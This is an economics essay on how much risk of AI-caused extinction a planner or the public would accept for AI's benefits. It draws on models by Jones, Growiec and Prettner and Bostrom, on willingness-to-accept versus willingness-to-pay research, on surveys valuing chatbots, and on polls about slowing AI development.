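In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a single planner both questions. They imagine an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over society's main decisions. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to as much as 30 percent in their main case. If they don't, everyone may die at once.

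With log utility, the planner accepts this AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 45 percent. The cutoff falls to 0.28 percent for a utility function with curvature between log utility and γ = 2.

For the payment question, they report results only for log utility, which they consider a conservative choice. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The figure is about 70 percent or more for all the growth and discount rates they try.

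On a log curve, one can work out where such a large number comes from. The share of consumption that the planner would keep is

e^(−δ × (v + g ÷ ρ))

where δ is the risk, v is the value of a year of life today in years of consumption, g is growth with AI, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. Suppose first that there is no growth and that v is 6, as in Jones's 2024 paper. For a 10 percent risk, the planner keeps 55 percent of consumption and pays 45 percent. Now add growth of 30 percent a year and discount it at 3 percent. The term g ÷ ρ is then 10, and the payment rises to 80 percent. The last step, from 80 to 87.5 percent, comes from a v of about 10.8, which Growiec and Prettner's results imply.

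Growth therefore explains most of the difference from the 45 percent that a person without AI would pay. It also makes the sacrifice less drastic than it sounds, because if consumption grows by 30 percent a year, someone who gives up 87.5 percent of it returns to today's level in about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoff of 0.28 percent has a different cause. Jones chooses ū so that the value of life matches the VSL, but Growiec and Prettner do not tie their utility curve to a VSL. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone on $47,000 a year would find life worth living on anything above $1 a year. On a log curve, this raises the value of a year of life only from 6 years' consumption to 10.8, but on the more curved one they prefer, the value rises to about 430. With a value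 of 6 and nothing else changed, the planner would accept a risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

Their finding that a planner would pay a lot for safety is therefore much more robust than their finding that a planner would accept almost no risk. The first holds even with Jones's value of life, as long as AI brings very fast growth, while the second depends mainly on where they place the zero of the utility scale. They also warn that this kind of curve links a person's attitude to uneven consumption over time with humanity's attitude to extinction, and that the two could differ.

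### Changing the value of life

Jones's results also depend on the $10 million figure. Economists get it mostly from wages and from surveys about what people would pay for safety, but Jones uses it in the 2024 paper to estimate how much risk people would accept. If people demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it, a figure based on what they would pay would be too low for that purpose.

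As an illustration, suppose the value of life should be 3.28 times as high, which is the average WTA/WTP ratio Tunçel and Hammitt found across all kinds of goods. The value of a statistical life becomes $32.8 million, and a year of life is worth 19.68 years of consumption instead of 6. The table repeats Jones's calculation with only the value of life changed.

| Utility curve | 10% growth: original | 10% growth: higher value | With death rate halved: original | With death rate halved: higher value |
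|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly log (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 15.4% | 57.2% | 40.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 26.5% | 25.5% |

When AI brings only growth, a higher value of life lowers the cutoff with γ = 2 by about two-thirds, from 4.9 to 1.6 percent. When AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls only from 29.0 to 26.3 percent. People are then trading lives for lives, so a higher value of life raises both what they stand to lose and what they stand to gain. With halved mortality, the cutoff never falls below 25 percent, however high the value of life.

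If this model is roughly right, the form of the question matters most when AI's promised benefits are economic. If a survey offered people higher incomes in return for a risk of extinction, their answers should depend much more on how they value safety than if it offered cures for cancer and heart disease. This assumes that people treat the years they would gain from medicine like the years they would lose to a catastrophe. Someone who regards the cures as a gain and the catastrophe as a loss would still accept a risk of less than 25 percent.

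Multiplying by 3.28 is doubtful because a VSL estimated from wages may already measure what people require to accept danger. Lashkari defines it this way, as the rise in pay that keeps a worker equally well off when the risk of death rises. If so, $10 million is the right input for the 2024 paper, and the 2025 paper needs a different figure. Dividing by 3.28 would lower what a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death from $100,000 to about $30,000.

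The wage evidence also suggests that the two values may be nearly the same. Among the men who changed jobs in Kniesner and colleagues' study, willingness to accept averaged only 17 percent more than willingness to pay. Raising the value of life by 17 percent would lower the cutoff with γ = 2 from 4.9 to 4.2 percent. But those estimates were imprecise and provide little information about people who avoid dangerous jobs, so the true ratio for a whole population could be well above 1.17. This evidence is compatible with any cutoff between 1.6 and 4.9 percent.

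Putting a higher value of life into the utility curve also creates a consistency problem, because it raises both what the planner would pay to reduce a risk and what the planner would demand to accept one. Tunçel and Hammitt measured a gap between these two amounts among similar people, and a single curve of this kind cannot reproduce such a gap for small risks. The recalculation shows how sensitive the cutoff is to the value of life, but it doesn't describe a person who has the gap.

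Ordinary updates to the figures matter less. With the U.S. Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life and the $56,000 in yearly consumption that Jones uses in the 2025 paper, a year of life is worth 6.3 times yearly consumption, and the cutoff is 4.6 percent.

A deeper problem is that no VSL comes from decisions about extinction. Both of Jones's papers treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see these as different, which might lower the cutoffs. One reason for a difference, given in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), is that having children can partly make up for the risk of individual deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction.

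Actual spending suggests a lower willingness to pay. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) examines US spending on deflecting asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now. The estimate is rough, since nobody knows exactly how much the programme reduced the risk. Governments may also spend little because they hope other countries will pay, or because voters find such small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so the low spending probably reflects politics more than how much people value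 survival.

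## Which world counts as the starting point

An economist building a model can choose which world the planner starts in. Jones starts his 2024 planner in a world without advanced AI and his 2025 planner in one where AI is on its way. Outside a model, people can disagree about the starting point, so a government's proposal to ban any AI system more capable than today's for ten years can look like a sacrifice to one person and ordinary caution to another.

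### Three starting points

Someone who compares the ban with a world without advanced AI will think she loses nothing from it. She would count a new system's benefits as gains and its danger as a loss. She would ask how much better life would have to become for her to accept the danger or, if the benefits are fixed, how much risk she would accept.

Someone else may start from today's world, in which people already use chatbots and coding assistants. The ban takes nothing from him either, because it covers only systems that don't exist yet, so his question about a new system is the same as hers. If a rule withdrew current tools, he would instead give up something he has in return for more safety, which is payment for an improvement. If a dangerous new system will arrive unless the government acts, the cost of the ban is a payment to avoid a worsening.

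A third person may start from the future she expects. If she is counting on AI to find a treatment for her illness within ten years, the ban is a loss to her, although she has never had the treatment. She already expects some danger, so reducing it is a gain, and she must decide which expected benefits she would give up for it. But if the government had announced the ban long ago and she was relying on it, cancelling it would take away safety she expected to have. She could then ask to be compensated for going without that improvement in safety.

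| Starting point | What counts as a loss | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | Any danger from AI | What benefits would make up for the danger? (WTA) |
| Today's AI tools | Losing those tools, or more danger than today | For a new system: what benefits would make up for the danger? (WTA) For current tools: what would you give up to be safer? (WTP) |
| The expected future | Growth and cures that fail to arrive, or more danger than expected | Which expected benefits would you give up to be safer? (WTP) |

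If losses weigh more than gains, the first starting point favours the ban and the third favours going ahead. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to describe the world without advanced AI as safe, and their opponents have a reason to deny it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the starting point is a world that is already deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within several decades. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks building it is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. A healthy person can refuse to play Russian roulette and stay healthy, but the patient has only months to live without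 the operation, which could kill him at once.

The roulette player starts out safe and would have to be paid to accept a worse situation. The patient is already in danger and gives something up to improve their situation, in part by accepting a risk of dying sooner. The surgery comparison therefore turns a question about willingness to accept into one about willingness to pay.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately,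 it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, for example, people have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years and is still more than 40.

The model can also count years after the launch as better than years before it. The cutoff is then

x = 1 − (years without AI ÷ years with AI) ÷ (quality of a year with AI ÷ quality of a year without it)

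| Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Quality of a year with AI, compared with now | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | The same | 97.1% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 40 | 60 | The same | 33.3% |
| 40 | 60 | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 40 | 60 | Ten times as good | 93.3% |

None of these numbers depends on the surgery comparison. A roulette player who stood to gain 1,400 years of life by surviving would have the same cutoff of 97.1 percent. Howard's young man refused to play for money because money could not lengthen his life. The high cutoffs come from the size of the prize and from the assumption that the thousandth extra year of life is worth as much as the first.

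Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. He notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the simple model treats it as an even bet. His later models discount future years and value each additional year less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 97 percent cutoff falls to 44 percent. It rises to 72 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good, then falls to 61 percent when he adds a curve from health economics for the declining value of extra years. Even that curve may overvalue extra years, because without discounting it implies that people would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years.

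A larger change comes from letting developers delay a launch, instead of choosing only between now and never. In another of Bostrom's models, they can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Launching at once is best only if the risk is below about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. This benefit is roughly canceled by people's 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would probably have succeeded. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years.

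With the same 40 and 1,400 years, the cutoff for an immediate launch is 97 percent if the alternative is never launching and 19 percent if the alternative is launching later. Bostrom advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

### Who counts, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today, when Bostrom's earlier work put so much weight on future generations. He also thinks the paper ignores what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would run to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even a 1 percent risk. That is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's figures are not evidence about it either, because they describe what would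 maximise years of life, whether or not people want that.

Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves future generations for later work. But one reader reran the model with some concern for later generations and pointed out that the restriction affects the results a great deal. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, the delay in the example with a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 9 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

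Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would also approve a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this plan monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants, whereas a gamble with a 97 percent chance of extinction would probably leave nobody. The reader concluded that anyone who rejects the plan and cares even slightly about future generations should also reject the gamble.

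In reply, Bostrom said the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These reasons to think the plan is worse than the gamble weaken the reader's argument. But in giving them, Bostrom also concedes that life expectancy, which is all the high cutoffs measure, is only part of what matters.

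Another objection is that surgeons need their patient's consent, but in Bostrom's model a planner works out the best date for everyone without asking them. Bostrom answered that patients presumably make the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He also expects the real decision about AI to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

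Consent is harder for an AI launch than for surgery because a single launch would affect billions of people. As Bostrom points out, people who are old or ill have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy. If AI would add 20 years to every life, then by his formula someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left would accept no more than 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the older person would want the launch and the younger one would refuse it.

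Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It treats the launch date as one person's choice, but nobody has that much control, and a badly run pause could also do harm. Still, he is right that refusing AI does not make people safe from death. How much risk this justifies depends on how long they would live without AI, which his simple model fixes at 40 more years.

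### What happens if people say no

Suppose ordinary medical research would extend life to 1,400 years without AI. AI would then add no years, and the cutoff in the simple model would fall from 97 percent to zero, or to 50 percent if AI also made each year twice as good. Bostrom accepts that progress in medicine would justify a longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

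Economic growth has the same effect in Jones's model. For an AI that makes consumption unlimited without lengthening lives, the cutoff is

δ* = 1 ÷ [1 + (γ − 1) × v] × 1 ÷ [1 + (γ − 1) × g ÷ r]

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is growth without AI and r is the total discount rate. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first fraction is 1/7. This is the distance between the utility of life today, which is 6, and the ceiling of 7, as a share of the ceiling. The second fraction is the part of that distance that ordinary growth would leave for AI to close. If the economy would otherwise stagnate, AI closes all of it, and the cutoff is 1/7, or 14.3 percent. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year, and r is also 2 percent, ordinary growth closes half of it and the cutoff is 7.1 percent.

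The next table extends the calculation to other growth rates, and to an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year.

| Yearly growth without AI | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI brings unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 26.8% | 28.6% |
| 0% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Someone who expects consumption without AI to shrink by 1 percent a year for a long time should therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects it to grow by 4 percent a year, even if they agree about everything AI would do. The first person's acceptable risk is about 11 times as large if AI brings 10 percent growth, and about 6 times as large if it brings unlimited consumption.

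In Houlden's extension of Jones's model, a society can use AI for some years and then stop. Adding 2 percent annual growth in the years without AI shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one case and makes AI not worth using at all in another. The effect is smaller when AI brings very fast growth, because 2 percent a year adds little for people who are already rich.

None of this depends on loss aversion. Whichever world she starts in, a consistent person compares the offer with the world she will get if she refuses. People can reasonably disagree about what that world would be, and their disagreement can look like a difference in attitudes to risk. If a survey on AI didn't describe the alternative, its results would mix the two.

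### Expectations as a starting point

Psychology matters when people also judge each outcome as a gain or a loss. Economists had usually assumed that people compare outcomes with what they have now. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that people compare them with what they recently expected to have. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the salary makes her richer than she was. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go.

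In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's utility is the ordinary benefit of what she gets plus a feeling of gain or loss relative to what she expected, with losses counting for more. If she expected several possible outcomes, she compares what she gets with each of them and weights each comparison by how likely she thought that outcome was. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. So people should pay more for a pair of shoes if they had thought they would probably buy them, because going home without the shoes would then feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect.

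The same reasoning applies to risk. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* considers a person who has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she had expected to buy insurance, she doesn't count the $55 as a loss, so she buys it. If she had expected to bear the risk, she prefers to keep it. The model therefore predicts that people demand more to take on an unexpected risk than they would pay to remove an expected one, so WTA again exceeds WTP.

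The person with λ = 2 in the earlier example would accept at most a 1 percent risk to get AI's benefits but, once she had them, would give them up only to remove a risk of at least 4 percent. If her starting point is what she expects, she can reach the 4 percent cutoff without having the benefits. If only feelings of gain and loss mattered, her cutoff would be 1 percent if she was sure that AI would not come, 2 percent if she thought it a toss-up, and 4 percent if she was sure that it would. At a 3 percent risk, a public with her preferences would want AI if it expected AI and a ban if it expected a ban, so either expectation could be self-fulfilling.

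Expectations also affect the comparison with surgery. A heart patient probably expected a normal lifespan, so his illness is a loss that the operation could reverse. But hardly anyone expects to live for 1,400 years, so for most people a launch would risk the 40 years they count on to gain years they never expected. In that respect it is closer to roulette. This makes little difference when the gain is very large. With λ = 2, the cutoff for 1,400 years falls only from 97 to 94 percent. But if AI would extend 40 years to 60, the cutoff falls from 33 to 20 percent. For someone who already counts on the 60 years, it is still 33 percent.

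The evidence that expectations set the starting point is suggestive. Kőszegi and Rabin call it an extreme assumption that expectations alone determine it. The mug experiments can't separate their theory from the older one, because people who receive a mug probably expect to keep it. Better evidence comes from the game show "Deal or No Deal", in which contestants choose between a sure offer and a suitcase containing an unknown prize. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Post and co-authors which found that contestants turned down better offers after several rounds of bad news. They seem to have compared the offers with the larger prizes they had recently hoped for. The stakes were real and very large, though people who go on game shows may not be typical. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) cites later experiments in which attitudes to risk reversed in ways the model can explain.

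None of this research concerned a risk of death or extinction. Kőszegi and Rabin also show that, under reasonable conditions, the starting point only slightly affects how people judge very large gambles over money, because the ordinary value of the outcomes outweighs feelings of gain and loss. If the same is true of survival, expectations may matter less for a large risk of catastrophe than the cutoffs of 1 and 4 percent suggest.

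### Will tolerance rise as people come to rely on AI?

If people judge AI against what they already have or expect, their tolerance for its risks should rise as its benefits become part of ordinary life. A patient whose treatment depends on AI would then accept more danger to keep it than she would have accepted to get it. She may also get used to the danger. Matthey (2008) addresses this growing acceptance of familiar risks in work on expectations and reference-dependent preferences.

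This is a prediction, and no study appears to have tracked whether the same people tolerate more risk of AI catastrophe as they come to depend on AI. There are also reasons to expect their tolerance to fall. If AI makes people richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, so in Jones's model they would accept less risk for it. An AI accident could also make the danger seem greater than people had expected, and they would then feel the extra danger as a loss.

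To test whether having AI changes how much risk people accept, researchers could give a useful AI tool to a random half of a group, wait several months, and ask everyone the same question about acceptable risk. Comparing existing AI users with non-users would not answer this, because the people who worry least about AI may be the first to use it. Researchers could then tell some of those given the tool that they were about to lose it, and ask again. This would help separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of expecting to keep it.

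## What surveys have asked people about AI

Economists have asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up the AI tools they already use, but the question leaves out the danger from AI. Pollsters have asked how carefully companies should develop AI, without including any amounts. The results can still help estimate how much danger today's tools might be worth and show what a better survey would have to ask.

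### A month without chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users of AI tools in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a randomly chosen sum of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. Each person answered yes or no to one sum, so nobody had to invent a price or had a reason to haggle. The researchers chose this willingness-to-accept question because users already have the tools.

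The share of people who refuse falls as the sum rises, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to those shares. The median WTA is the sum that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, so if 30 percent of users would still refuse $50, the fiftieth dollar adds 30 cents to the mean.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
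| Median WTA for one month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean monthly value per user multiplied by the number of users and by 12. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates it at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

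The mean is about 11 times the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. In March 2026, 12 percent refused even $500 to give them up. The researchers capped values at $500, and the mean depends heavily on that cap. On a curve of the same type with the same mean and median, a cap of $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200, and removing the cap would make the mean infinite. The New Zealand road survey had the same problem with people who refused every saving. The median doesn't depend on the cap, so it is the safer guide to how much a typical user values the tools.

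The samples came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers excluded people who had never used AI, so the results apply only to users. The offers were also hypothetical, and someone who turns down $100 in a three-minute survey might accept it if the offer were real.

The median has risen quickly from 52 cents in a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024. The surveys can't show whether it rose because people grow attached to AI as it becomes part of their lives or because the tools improved a great deal over those 15 months. Regular users ask for more than infrequent users, with a median about $37 a month higher, but that gap could also reflect either attachment or usefulness, since people who find a tool more useful will use it more.

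### What people pay for the same tools

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask what users would pay to keep their tools, so their surveys give no WTA/WTP ratio for AI. They found that about a quarter of users had a subscription, counting those whose employers paid for it. They also cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Even if American users had spent all of that, each would have paid only about $12 a month on average, an eighth of the $98 they would charge on average to give the tools up.

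This should not be called a ratio of 8, because what people spend is not the most they would spend, and most users have a free version. Someone who would pay $60 a month to keep a chatbot spends nothing if it is free. The comparison also understates what the tools are worth to subscribers because, as Nguyen points out, people who give up a product also stop paying for it. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and would want another $30 to go without the tool values it at $50.

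Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by telling half of a sample that free access is about to end and asking whether they would pay one of the same seven sums for another month. If the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay were 3.28, Tunçel and Hammitt's overall average, people who want an average of $124.50 to give up the tools would pay about $38 to keep them.

### How much danger today's chatbots are worth

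A simple calculation turns these valuations into an acceptable level of risk. A mean of $124.50 a month is $1,494 a year. Dividing that by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million gives a yearly risk of death of about 1.5 in 10,000. By this calculation, the average user would be better off without the tools if the risk were higher than that.

The $1,494 is what people would demand to give up the tools, while the $10 million may be what they would pay for safety. Comparing these amounts makes sense only for someone who already has the tools and faces the danger. Someone who has the tools and learns of a new danger must lose either the tools or her safety, so her safety should be valued at what she would demand to give it up. Someone with neither the tools nor the danger would pay to get the tools but demand payment to accept the danger.

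The next table shows how much this matters if we assume, for illustration, that people would demand 3.28 times as much to give up either the tools or safety as they would pay to get them.

| Where the person starts | Value of the tools | Value of safety | Break-even yearly risk, mean user | Break-even yearly risk, median user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tools and the danger | WTA | WTP ($10 million VSL) | 149 in a million | 14 in a million |
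| With the tools, before the danger | WTA | WTA ($32.8 million VSL) | 46 in a million | 4 in a million |
| With neither | WTP | WTA ($32.8 million VSL) | 14 in a million | 1.3 in a million |

The break-even risk ranges from 1.3 to 149 in a million, a factor of more than 100, even though the tools and the danger are the same. The starting point accounts for a factor of about 11, and the choice between the mean and the median accounts for another 11. An economist adding up costs and benefits for the whole country would use the mean, because a few people's large losses count in the total. The median is better for predicting a vote among users, since half of them would give up the tools at a lower risk.

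These results concern the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 and leave out the cures and economic growth that more advanced AI might bring. A yearly risk of 1.5 in 10,000 adds up to about 0.6 percent over forty years, while Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a one-time risk of 4.9 percent for an AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year. The planner gets far more in return, so the difference doesn't show that the public is more cautious.

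The valuations also cover one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps using it. An office worker might want a lot of money to be the only person in the building without a chatbot, but much less if her colleagues and competitors lost theirs too. Other users could lose more if everyone stopped, for instance if they rely on services that other people run with AI. A ban to prevent a catastrophe would take the tools from everyone, so a survey to value it should ask about a month in which nobody had them. One person's decision to stop would also barely change the risk of a catastrophe.

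### What polls offer and what they threaten

Polls about AI differ in whether they mention a benefit, a danger or both. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about the pace of AI development without mentioning benefits or dangers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In that poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

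Other questions mention only a danger. Most Americans in a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The share was 63 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These answers measure how dangerous people think AI is, but a person who thinks AI might destroy humanity can still want it, as Bostrom's heart patient wants an operation that could kill him.

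Some pollsters ask about benefits and dangers separately. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers both, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. Separate questions can show that people hold both views, but not which would matter more to them if they had to choose.

A smaller group of questions makes people choose between caution and faster progress. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent preferred slow development even if it delayed breakthroughs. A Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked people to choose between careful development and rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".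 It also asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of innovation was more important, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares support for strict regulation of AI "because of its potential risks" with support for minimal regulation to promote innovation. A question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contrasts government safety reviews with helping American companies develop AI quickly.

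| Poll | The cautious choice | What stands against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slow development | Earlier breakthroughs | 77% cautious |
| Balara (Fox News, December 2025) | Careful development | Staying ahead of countries like China | 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government safety reviews | Faster development by US companies | 69% to 19% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation | Innovation | 59% to 25% |
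| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Faster AI development | 86% to 9% |
| International Business Times (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | Safety | Staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% to 14% |

Large majorities chose caution whether the alternative was breakthroughs, innovation or a lead over China. The order of the percentages is not meaningful, because the pollsters asked different people in different months, and "strict regulation" is a stronger demand than "careful development". The results therefore don't show that people care less about innovation than about breakthroughs. None of the questions offered a specific benefit that a respondent might badly want, such as a treatment for dementia.

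In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73 percent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Bostrom's model, by contrast, gives older people reason to accept a higher risk from AI because they have fewer years to lose. Older voters may not expect AI to lengthen their lives, or they may care more about their grandchildren than the model assumes. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily AI users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. The gap should be larger if having AI makes people much more relaxed about its dangers. However, these surveys measured concern and worry, not the highest risk people would accept, and people who take up AI may differ from those who don't in other ways.

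### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The first policy was a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. The second was mandatory guardrails, including measures to stop AI from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. The third was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with them.

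| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

Support for the same ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was guardrails. Opposition to new data centers also depended on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's results, 57 percent of voters would keep them out of their community if the alternative was data centers with no rules for AI, but only 38 percent would if the alternative included guardrails.

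Voters with consistent preferences could produce this apparent framing effect. Someone who likes guardrails best, then a ban, then no regulation would choose the ban over no regulation but reject it in favor of guardrails. As in Bostrom's and Jones's models, the appeal of a choice depends on what happens otherwise. In a true framing effect, answers would change even though the policies stayed the same and only the description of the voters' starting point differed.

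The options offered could also explain why polls disagree about a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate one until AI was proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development a year later, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when it is the only cautious option may prefer a milder policy.

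The AI Policy Institute asked voters eight differently worded questions about government oversight of AI. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, which the institute presents as evidence that support persists when the question changes. But the same voters answered all eight questions, and the questions described different policies, from tests for national security risks to mandatory guardrails. The results show that many forms of oversight are popular, but not how much anyone's answer would change if the policy stayed the same and the status quo were different.

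### No price, no probability, no starting point

None of these polls measures willingness to pay or willingness to accept. To find the most someone would give up for safety, a pollster has to specify how much of the benefit they would lose. "Even if it slows down AI development" could mean a delay of a month or of twenty years, and the 86 percent would include both voters who would tolerate only a month and those who would tolerate twenty years.

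The polls also don't state how large the danger is, so respondents rely on their own estimates. Suppose two people want strict safety standards. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone and would accept a 5 percent chance in return for its benefits. The other thinks the chance is one in a million and would accept no risk at all. They give the same answer for different reasons, and only the first would change her mind if she came to believe the chance was 1 percent.

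Groups that disagree about how serious AI's risks are can still favor similar policies. YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred guardrails to no regulation. Republicans may want guardrails against risks they consider moderate, or they may have other risks in mind.

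An Australian survey called SARA comes closest to asking for a probability. In the survey, 94 percent of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as aviation. A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight is well below one in a million. If respondents meant to apply that standard to a single decision to launch advanced AI, their risk cutoff would be tens of thousands of times lower than the 4.9 percent in Jones's model. But they may have been thinking of ordinary accidents with AI products, and they had little reason to ask for less safety because the question didn't require them to give up anything in return.

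Most polls don't specify a starting point for respondents, although some wordings suggest one. A question about delaying breakthroughs presents them as something people can expect and would have to give up. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether companies should hold off building AI systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which presents the danger as new. If losses weighed heavily in these answers, people should be more cautious when the danger is presented as new than when the benefits are presented as something to give up. But 82 percent agreed that companies should wait, between the 77 percent who would accept delayed breakthroughs and the 86 percent who would accept slower development. This is very weak evidence against a framing effect, since the three questions also differ in almost every other respect.

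### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment appears to have asked randomly chosen groups about the same AI benefit and the same risk of catastrophe while changing only the starting world. So nobody knows whether the two framings give different risk cutoffs, or how large any difference is. The experiment would be fairly simple to run.

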